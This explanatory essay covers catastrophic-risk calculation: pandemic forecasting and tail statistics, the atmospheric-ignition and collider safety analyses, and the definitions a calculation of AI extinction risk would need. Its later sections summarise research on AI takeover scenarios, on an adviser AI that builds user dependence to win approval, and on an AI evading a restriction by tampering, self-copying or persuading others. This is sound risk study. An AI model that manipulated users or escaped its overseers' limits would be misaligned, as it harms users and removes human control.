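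Forecasts can change behavior. Suppose 10,000 people will die if nobody publishes a forecast, and each predicted death frightens people enough to prevent 0.6 of a death. If a forecaster publishes 10,000, only 4,000 people will die, and the forecast will seem wrong even though the original calculation was correct. A forecast of 6,250 would come true, because it would prevent 3,750 deaths, but more people would die than if the forecaster had published 10,000. A self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome varies smoothly with the forecast and stays within fixed limits, but finding it requires knowing how strongly people will react.

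Forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting what will happen if people do not change their behavior. Such a forecast is useful for choosing a policy, but if people do change, nobody can check it directly. For example, modelers have estimated that unrestrained COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries as it did.

If each case leads to the next after exactly T days, R is the factor by which cases grow in T days. Cases that rise 15% a day imply an R of 2.0 if T is five days and 2.7 if it is seven. R is above 1 either way, so it is more certain that the outbreak is growing than what R is. Measurements of R are also delayed, because the cases counted today are people infected some time ago. If infections double every five days and reports lag by ten, there are already four times as many new infections as the reports show. For a new disease, epidemiologists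 can estimate R0 only once people have started infecting one another.

### The record of COVID-19 forecasts

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions every week and later compared them with what happened. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

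*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. The measure of error penalizes a forecast both for giving a wide range and for missing the outcome. Eighteen models had less error than a naive model that predicted next week's deaths would equal last week's. An ensemble, which combined the submitted forecasts, had 39% less error than the naive model.

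Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those for one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all the states, and their error was then 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error. The naive model got worse even faster over the first four weeks, so the better models did improve on it. But they tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling, the times when hospitals most need a warning.

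Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, which follow cases by some weeks. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that only seven of 22 teams beat the naive model at the state level. Ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time contained it less than half the time during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In its last set, reported cases fell outside the 95% range in most places, even one week ahead.

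These failures are not evidence against the threshold, because cases still rose when R was above 1 and fell when it was below. The forecasters could not predict when R would cross 1, which depended on new variants and on what people would do. Cramer and colleagues add that teams were supposed to allow for all possible changes in policy and behavior, but most assumed a particular course for them.

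### The largest pandemics

Nobody can forecast a single epidemic far ahead, so statisticians have tried to learn about the worst ones from historical records. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million because a few disasters, such as the Black Death, caused most of the deaths.

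They concluded that the distribution has a heavy tail, of a kind where the chance of more than x deaths is proportional to x^(−1/ξ) for large x, and they estimated ξ at 1.62. An epidemic ten times as deadly is then only about four times as rare. Height has a thin tail, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. If ξ is 1 or more, the average of the distribution is infinite, and the average of any actual list of epidemics keeps jumping as new epidemics are added.

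Exponential growth helps to explain such a tail, because it turns small uncertainties about the growth rate into enormous uncertainties about deaths. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that growth rates can have a thin tail while deaths have a heavy one. Suppose an epidemic grows at rate r for time t and kills e^(rt) people, and that the probability of r exceeding u is e^(−cu), which falls off quickly. Deaths exceed x when r exceeds (ln x)/t, which has probability x^(−c/t), a power law.

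The true average cannot be infinite, since no disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale of death tolls so that the world's population lay at infinity, fitted the tail on that scale, and converted the result back. For epidemics with over 200,000 deaths, this gave an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. The estimate is higher because it allows for disasters that could have happened but have not. They argue that officials should never use models like Kermack and McKendrick's for precaution, because an average outcome hides the extremes. That is a good reason to distrust a single forecast, but a health ministry still has to decide whether to trace contacts or close schools. The models can at least help with that, while a table of past epidemics cannot.

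The evidence for the power law is also weaker than it looks. Death tolls for ancient plagues are often anecdotal, so Cirillo and Taleb varied each toll by up to 20% and dropped up to seven events at random, and ξ stayed above 1. These checks address errors in the data but not the choice of curve. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Álvaro Corral (2020) fitted a log-normal distribution, whose average is finite, to the same 72 epidemics. He found that it matched them equally well, and that artificial data drawn from it passed the same tests for a heavy tail. The two curves are close over the recorded range but separate beyond it. With Corral's fitted values, about one epidemic in 60 would kill more than a billion people under the power law, and about one in 400 under the log-normal. We cannot tell from the data which curve is right, and estimating the risk of human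 extinction means extending the curves even further beyond the data.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated the yearly probability of extreme epidemics. They used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and measured intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. The distribution of intensities also had a heavy tail. The number of new epidemics a year varied ninefold over the period, so they let that number vary while keeping the distribution of intensities fixed. The yearly chance of an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza then ranged from 0.27% to 1.9%. At the rate of new epidemics from 2000 to 2019, an epidemic that intense would occur every 400 years on average.

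They also put the chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime at 38%. This figure assumes a disease that kills eight times as fast as COVID-19 did, to allow for the lockdowns and other measures that held COVID-19 back. At the observed death rate, such a pandemic would recur every 59 years on average, which makes the lifetime chance about 82%.

In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would recur in less than 12,000 years if a vaccine took a year to arrive. Killing half the world's population in a year would be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event in their data. Extending their power law to that intensity gives about 10,000 years, but no observations support the curve that far out.

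An engineered pathogen might not follow the curve, because the assumption of a fixed distribution of intensities is about diseases that emerged naturally. A natural pathogen that kills its hosts too soon has less chance to spread, but someone designing a pathogen to kill would not be bound by what tends to evolve. A deliberate release could also start many chains of infection at once, making it much less likely that they would all die out by chance. We also can't infer from the rate of past epidemics how often people will attempt a release. On the other hand, the record could overstate the risk, because Marani and colleagues left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and a future pathogen would meet both.

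## Has a calculation ever ruled out a global catastrophe?

Physicists have twice tried to settle by calculation whether a feared catastrophe could happen. Neither catastrophe had any precedent, so they couldn't extend a curve beyond the recorded cases, as statisticians do to estimate the risk of the worst epidemics. In the 1940s some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Around 2000, and again in 2008, people feared that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. The atmospheric calculation eventually became about as conclusive as physics gets, but not until years after the first bombs.

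### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley about building an atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked what the heat of the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei repel one another, but when hot enough, they collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. If that energy heated the neighboring air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that this was extremely unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, conclude that before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists could not strictly rule out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

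Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in 1946 in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. The reaction can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, so they calculated both rates at each temperature. Where they were unsure, they chose assumptions that overstated the danger. They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse, and that every fusion released 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), the most they thought a likely reaction could give. The air loses energy because hot nuclei pass it to electrons, which give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes.

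They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. As with k in a reactor, the threshold is 1, but here the danger is below 1. The factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures and fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 a little above 10 MeV. That is more than 100 billion degrees, while a bomb heats the air to a few million.

A safety factor of 1.6 would be a thin margin if anyone could reach that temperature. But the hot region would also have to be about 57 meters in radius, or the particles from the fusion reactions would escape with their energy. Just heating the nuclei in a sphere of that size to 10 MeV would take about 20,000 megatons, a million times the energy of Trinity. In a region that large, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which raises the safety factor further.

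Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could not exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn. They thought more work was highly desirable because the argument was so complex and its experimental basis so poor. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the laboratory did not directly tell the experimenters the purpose of the measurements. The experimenters found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed.

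In 1975, after a magazine article revived the fear, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the calculation by computer. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reports the results. The physicists assumed that nitrogen fused five times as readily as it would if its nuclei fused every time they touched, and simulated a 375-megaton explosion. The reactions in the air soon stopped, after producing less than 2.5% as much energy as the explosion. Batzel, the laboratory's director, called ignition "completely impossible". He added that even if nitrogen were many times as reactive as the best fusion fuel known, hot air would still lose energy faster than it gained it. He also noted that stars have kept nitrogen at high temperatures for billions of years, and nobody has seen it burn abnormally fast there.

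Livermore physicists later calculated that igniting the sea would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the sea contains. By then they knew that real conditions were below the threshold and how far below.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number from this episode is probably not real. Robert Oppenheimer took Teller's worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. In the usual telling, he said the project would have stopped if the chance of ignition had been more than three in a million, but calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

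Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of ignition. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, he said that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. The physicist Max Tegmark has nevertheless named the chance that people lose control of a very powerful AI the "Compton constant", after the story.

The physics also gives reason to doubt the figure of three in a million. LA-602 compares the rates at which the reaction would gain and lose energy, and contains no probability. If the loss exceeds the gain at every temperature, the reaction cannot spread. A figure like three in a million could only describe how much the physicists doubted their own data and reasoning, which is much harder to calculate than the rates.

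Such doubt was reasonable in 1945. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists with taking Teller's worry seriously, but objects that they checked it in secret, without outside reviewers, while working on a weapon they wanted to succeed. He suggests that an independent team should have analyzed the problem, and another should have looked for the strongest case against going ahead.

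### Colliders and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was built to smash particles together at close to the speed of light. As the laboratory prepared to start it, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the ordinary up and down quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract nuclei and convert them, and eventually the whole Earth, into more of itself. Wilczek did not think such a disaster plausible, but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how questions about RHIC's safety then spread through the media. People also feared that a collision could create a black hole, or tip empty space into a state of lower energy. A bubble of that state would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything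 in its path.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established laws of physics firmly excluded all three. They also discussed an argument that relies less on theory. Cosmic rays are particles from space, some with far more energy than any collider can give them, and they have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have done so already.

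The argument gives a numerical bound on the risk. Suppose each collision has a chance p of destroying the body it happens in. A body then survives N collisions with probability about e^(−pN), which is below 5% if p is more than 3/N. A body that has survived N collisions is therefore good evidence that p is no more than 3/N, in which case n further collisions carry a risk of at most about 3n/N.

*Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives the collision counts for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was about to start near Geneva. Over four billion years, cosmic rays have caused about 6 × 10²² collisions of at least the LHC's energy on Earth and 7 × 10²⁶ in the Sun. Ten years of running the LHC would cause 10¹⁷. The Earth's survival therefore bounds the risk from those ten years at about 5 in a million, and the Sun's survival bounds it at about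 4 in 10 billion. Calculating these bounds doesn't require knowing what the dangerous object would be or how it would form.

The comparison needs some assumptions. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), which physicists wrote for CERN, assumes that special relativity holds at cosmic-ray energies. The reviewers also note that the number of comparable collisions is lower if the most energetic cosmic rays are heavy nuclei instead of single protons, by a factor of about 56 if they are all iron.

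Speed is a more serious difficulty. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the products keep moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a head-on collision between two beams in a collider can leave products almost at rest. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, 1999) therefore considers cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions produced, and newly forming stars would absorb them. If strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy those stars, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. This gave a risk of less than 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

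Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found ways strangelets could in principle evade these bounds. In a revised version of their review, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues accepted that strangelets with certain unfortunate properties would invalidate all such bounds. Kent's objections did not apply to the theoretical reasons for thinking dangerous strangelets do not exist. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz had admitted that someone can always invent a hypothesis to defeat such an argument, and claimed only that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

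To rule out danger from black holes made in colliders, physicists at first relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that tiny black holes evaporate at once. Nobody had observed this, and some physicists hoped to use colliders to test it, so critics asked whether safety should depend on it. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each covering the case where the previous one fails. First, several theories besides Hawking's imply that tiny black holes decay. Second, if they do not decay, they probably cannot shed their electric charge either, and the Earth would have stopped and kept any charged ones made by cosmic rays, evidently without harm. Third, if they are both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will otherwise last, or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron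 stars. These stars are dense enough to stop a fast black hole, and astronomers observe many that are very old.

### The evidence of survivors

Arguments from the Earth's own survival have a flaw that the RHIC reviewers missed. Suppose cosmic rays destroy 99% of planets before anyone evolves on them. Everyone who exists still lives on a planet that escaped, and sees the same long, safe history as people in a universe where the collisions are harmless. We therefore cannot infer from the Earth's survival which of these universes we live in.

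Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made this point in 2005, five years after RHIC began running. They used the date of the Earth's formation as evidence instead of its survival. Suppose disasters that would wipe out our region of space happened every 100 million years on average. The region would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting another billion years, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed very early. The Earth formed relatively late, which would be unlikely if such disasters were frequent. Combining this reasoning with the RHIC review's comparison of natural and artificial collisions, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

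*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the new bound depends on a model of when planets formed and on the original review being right about everything else. The argument from white dwarfs avoids the bias more simply, because we would still be here to notice if distant ones were missing. This argument does not work for a change in empty space itself, because the bubble would reach us at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming.

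### When the argument is wrong

Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That paper objects that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be far larger than such a number. Ord and colleagues had already put this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

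P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the risk of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then raises the total risk to about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. With 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Reducing the stated risk to 10⁻⁴⁰ would hardly change the total, because almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

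Assuming that one in 1,000 arguments is flawed is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never lead to a retraction. The strangelet calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the calculation would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. That is over a million times the yearly risk it was meant to establish.

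The weak point is P(X | not A). A flawed safety argument does not make a disaster likely, since its conclusion may still be true. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the total would be back to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody really knows this number, and they use the formula to show how small it must be for the risk to be acceptable. If people would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and its safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, then P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. I find this more useful for deciding what a safety report should add than for estimating the LHC's danger.

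It favors several independent arguments over one very precise argument. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's arguments partly follow this structure, but they are not fully independent, because the same two people developed them and a deep enough error in physics could affect all three.

Some critics worried that the formula would forbid everything, because no one can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel.

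### Castle Bravo

Experts made an error of this kind in Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on March 1, 1954. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. Its fuel contained lithium-6, which they had expected to react, and lithium-7, which they had treated as inert. In the explosion, lithium-7 turned into tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

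Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because physicists of his day did not know about radioactivity. The error at Castle Bravo was in the model, which left out a reaction, although the theory was adequate and the arithmetic may have been perfect. Ord finds this troubling for the earlier question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, because the scientists had spent longer on Castle Bravo's yield and knew more about fusion by then.

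The designers of Castle Bravo wanted a best estimate of the yield, whereas LA-602 was meant to give an upper bound and exaggerated the danger on purpose. A bound can also fail if it leaves out a reaction, but Batzel's point about the best fusion fuel covers even reactions that nobody has thought of, provided they release energy no faster than a fuel far more reactive than any known. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) says he is glad that the physicists got the lithium wrong and the nitrogen right. They were lucky that the mistake was in the calculation with the smaller stakes, but luck was only part of why the nitrogen calculation held.

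### What is missing for AI

The physicists started from well-tested laws. Nitrogen nuclei behave the same way in a bomb, an accelerator and a star, so a measurement in one is evidence about the others. Nobody has comparable laws connecting how developers train an AI system to what it will do once it is more capable than they are.

Nature also offers no reassuring precedent. Cosmic rays have caused collisions like those in a collider trillions of times without disaster, but advanced AI has not existed before. The nearest comparison is the arrival of humans among less intelligent animals, and Nielsen notes that people have wiped out many species simply because it was convenient. One case is too few for a statistical estimate, but it gives little reason to think AI would be safe.

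The best substitute would be a bound that holds whatever the details. In hot air, for example, radiation removes energy faster than any plausible reaction can supply it. We know of no process that would reliably keep an AI system from becoming powerful enough that people lose control. Bomb designers also found it very difficult to ignite even liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb, as Bethe told Horgan, which made an accidental fusion reaction in air, a worse fuel, hard to believe in. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems more capable, and they keep succeeding.

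The formula for model error therefore matters little for current estimates of the risk from AI, which range from under 1% to about 50%. If someone puts the risk at 10%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unnoticed flaw in the estimate barely changes the figure. The formula would matter a great deal if someone claimed to have shown that a system had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction.

### How low to set the bar

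Without such a calculation, people still have to decide how seriously to take the danger. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before it deserves attention. Precautions that cost C and would prevent a loss of L are worth taking if the probability of that loss exceeds C/L, so a loss a thousand times as large makes this threshold a thousand times lower.

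Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. He does not claim to know that AI is dangerous, but he argues that wrongly dismissing the danger would be far worse than wrongly investigating it, so anyone who wants to set it aside carries the heavier burden of proof. To show how badly institutions can misjudge a risk, he cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had set a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman asked put the chance at about one in 100.

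If the bar for attention is low enough, even an invented disaster would clear it, so clearing it is not evidence that a risk is real. The reply about the pencil helps by requiring a plausible mechanism before the stakes are considered. Many leading AI researchers think loss of control has such a mechanism, though others with similar expertise disagree.

Price also offers commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. But he does not say what would correspond to a flight, and a limit of one in 10 million per year is far stricter than the same limit per action.

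## What would have to be defined before AI extinction risk could be calculated?

A limit of one in 10 million means little until someone defines the event it applies to. To calculate the risk of extinction from AI, a theory would need variables that describe the state of the world, a rule for how AI changes them, and a boundary between the states in which humanity survives and those in which it does not. The risk would be the probability of crossing that boundary within a given time. In the simplest reactor theory, the only variable is the number of neutrons, and k determines how that number changes.

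Extinction itself is hard to define in the case of AI. Critch and Krueger ask whether humanity would be extinct if digital copies of human minds carried on after the last biological person had died, but leave the question open. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, points out that philosophers who write about AI destroying humanity may also mean that the population shrinks drastically over thousands of years, or that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Two people could therefore agree about everything AI will do and still give different figures for the risk.

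The calculation would also need a boundary in time, and a useful one would be the point where people lose the ability to prevent extinction, well before the last death.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI prepotent if it changes the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people cannot stop it. Their definition centers on that loss of control, so a system already in use counts as newly deployed at the moment it becomes prepotent.

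The definition of prepotence does not mention intelligence. Many earlier arguments started from what Bostrom called superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger think an AI could endanger humanity with far fewer abilities. They give three examples: doing science and engineering better than all the world's experts together, copying itself faster than people can respond, and persuading nations to hand over their resources. A virus can kill a large animal just by getting past its immune system and multiplying. Bostrom's argument that people could not stop a superintelligence also assumes it would behave roughly like a rational agent pursuing a goal, which the definition of prepotence does not require.

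The definition is easier to accept than to apply. It compares an AI's impact with that of farming and industry but gives no scale for the comparison. It also depends on whether people could stop the system if they tried. Fermi could measure the neutron multiplication factor, k, in piles too small to sustain a chain reaction, but an experimenter who tried to stop an AI and found that nobody could would learn this only after losing control of it.

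Prepotence may also depend on what else exists. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, a group releases a powerful system that lacks one key ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that provides that ability, and the system learns of the algorithm and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent AI, and testing either product alone would not have detected prepotence. The variables would therefore have to describe the rest of the world as well as the system.

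Critch and Krueger argue that an arbitrarily chosen prepotent technology would probably cause human extinction, because humans are fragile. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, so most large changes to the Earth would kill us, whereas machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. Calculating that probability requires a probability distribution over the technologies people might build, which depends on how much care they take. The fraction of fission neutrons that emerge late, by contrast, doesn't depend on how careful the engineers are. Critch and Krueger concede that without "a rigorous theory of global human safety" it is hard to say how much risk any particular system presents.

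A technology is prepotent only if people could not stop it even by unanimous agreement. The definition therefore also leaves out an important case, in which humanity keeps the ability to save itself until the end but never uses it. Critch and Krueger mention this possibility but do not pursue it.

### Five routes to extinction

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans into five categories, based on whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, a few individuals or an AI. Every case fits at least one category, and assigning each case to the first that fits prevents overlap. The paper illustrates each category with a story, presented as a possibility rather than a prediction.

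| Who intends to kill | What happens first | What kills people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots replace people as workers, consumers and voters | Starvation, as solar panels and machinery take over farmland |
| States | Governments program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically | A war that escalates until almost nobody is left |
| Institutions | Robotics companies become self-sufficient and fight their own governments | A pathogen that one company releases, with a vaccine for its own staff |
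| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse in a simulated world until their plan works | A coordinated attack across the globe |
| An AI | A social media AI obtains a copy of a more general AI, and together they seize the internet | A war, after which machines harvest living things, including people, for materials |

Since the categories do not overlap, the total probability is the sum of five probabilities. This helps only if someone can estimate all five, and the stories suggest that no single theory could do so. Starvation depends on whether land earns more from crops or from solar panels, and on who has the votes to protect the crops. The war depends on how governments write their rules for retaliation. Epidemiologists could model the pathogen once it was loose, but their equations do not cover a company's decision to release it. Every runaway reactor has k above 1, whatever the operators did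 wrong, but these five routes have no such quantity in common. The closest thing to a shared variable is how much of the economy or the armed forces people have handed over to machines. In four of the stories they have first handed over much of one or the other, but the terrorists in the remaining story do not need this to happen.

The taxonomy sorts deaths by who is to blame. It classes the drone war as intentional because someone intended to kill some people, even if nobody wanted everyone dead. This may help in deciding whom to restrain, but it is of little help in deciding what to measure.

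Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether harm is intended, whether the AI succeeds at something bad or fails at something good, and whether one agent or several are involved. Each dimension has two or three values, which gives 192 combinations. An attack with biological or nuclear weapons is one of the simplest risks, because a single actor causes harm through a direct chain of events. Chin recommends traditional risk management for such chains and different methods where there is feedback. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also holds that a single "rogue AI" cannot represent all the mechanisms by which AI could cause extinction, and it gives no probability of extinction.

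### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The routes also differ in how fast they unfold. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which a superintelligent AI abruptly causes a catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind by imagining 2040 with several problems, none of which would kill everyone by itself: AI-made falsehoods have ruined public debate, hackers break in through household devices, governments watch everyone, and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone.

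The important variable for a theory to track is society's resilience. Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than s, and the yearly chance of a shock larger than s is e^(−s). If s is 10, the chance of collapse is about one in 22,000 a year. If a series of minor troubles reduces s to 3, the chance rises to about one in 20, although the shocks are no more severe than before. Anyone who investigated only the final shock would miss the loss of resilience that made collapse more likely. Kasirzadeh explicitly leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

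People might also lose power without any shock. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, politics and culture as AI takes over the work that people now do. Levine describes a trading program that outperforms human traders, although even its makers can't say why. Firms that refuse to use it lose to firms that do. The first of Critch and Tsimerman's stories shows how such a process could end in extinction. The process could also leave people alive but powerless, which would count as existential only if the loss of power were irreversible.

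Human influence is hard to measure. Two governments could both follow an AI's advice 99% of the time, even if officials in one would reject bad advice and officials in the other no longer could. Their records would look the same as long as the advice was good. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include distinguishing helpful AI from AI that displaces people, and finding the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically weakened. The paper, which is about the military, says researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

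Some researchers have found exact thresholds in small models. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes an AI adviser that tries to earn one person's approval over a session of many rounds. It can be as helpful as possible, or it can give a reply that earns less approval now but makes the person more dependent. In one example, such a reply costs 0.1 units of approval and in effect earns 0.01 in every later round, while the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. Over n later rounds the gain is worth

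0.01 × 19(1 − 0.95ⁿ)

which first exceeds 0.1 when n is 15. The best strategy for the adviser therefore never builds dependence in a session of 15 rounds, but does in a session of 16.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates a society whose members lose skills as they rely on AI. Human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80, and falls most steeply when AI capability reaches about 0.85. A threshold appeared with every combination of settings tested, but its position varied. Nobody knows how to place real AI systems on that scale, so we can't use the model to determine whether they have already passed the threshold.

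These results are precise because the modelers chose the definitions. In the adviser model, one of the person's two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, so the loss from dependence is easy to calculate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. assume AI progress will continue without interruption. This is a real gap because a society close to collapse might no longer be able to build chips or power data centers.

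### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) doubt that a model could include everything that matters and still be simple enough to solve. They start from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that almost any goal people might specify would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

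The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds because it only covers goals pursued to the extreme. Every goal could become dangerous at some level of optimization without any AI ever reaching such a level. A stronger claim would be that some single level is dangerous for every goal. Calculating risk would require even more, because we would have to know the level at which each goal becomes dangerous. In a forum post about the paper, also called *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik admits not yet knowing how to formalize "optimisation power".

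The argument for the hypothesis has four steps.

1. People cannot specify their values perfectly, because ideas like happiness or being alive are hard to express in terms of physics. If the goal is to maximize the number of smiling humans, microscopic pictures of smiling humans might satisfy the specification.
2. An AI with a flawed goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource. To make enough tiny pictures, it might dismantle much of the Earth.
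3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their surroundings. People would also resist, which gives the AI a reason to kill them first.
4. Restrictions would not hold a sufficiently powerful AI. Suppose its makers draw a chalk circle around a robot and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone outside to act for it, build a second robot, damage its own cameras so that it no longer sees the circle, or do something nobody thought of.

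Kovarik and colleagues ask what a model would need to contain to test whether these steps are right, but they do not try to settle that question themselves. For example, a model in which the Moon stands still, however good it is in other respects, cannot test the argument that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. They apply the same reasoning to each step, and also require the model to be an honest attempt to represent reality.

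| What the model needs | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Human concerns that are not basic features of the model | An agent with two actions, labeled "help" and "harm" |
| Surroundings that an agent can alter or take apart almost anywhere | Gather Town, a virtual meeting place made of inert parts |
| Outcomes that represent human extinction | Coast Runners, a boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
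| At least one way around restrictions: other agents, self-copying, tampering, or effects unknown to the designer | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |
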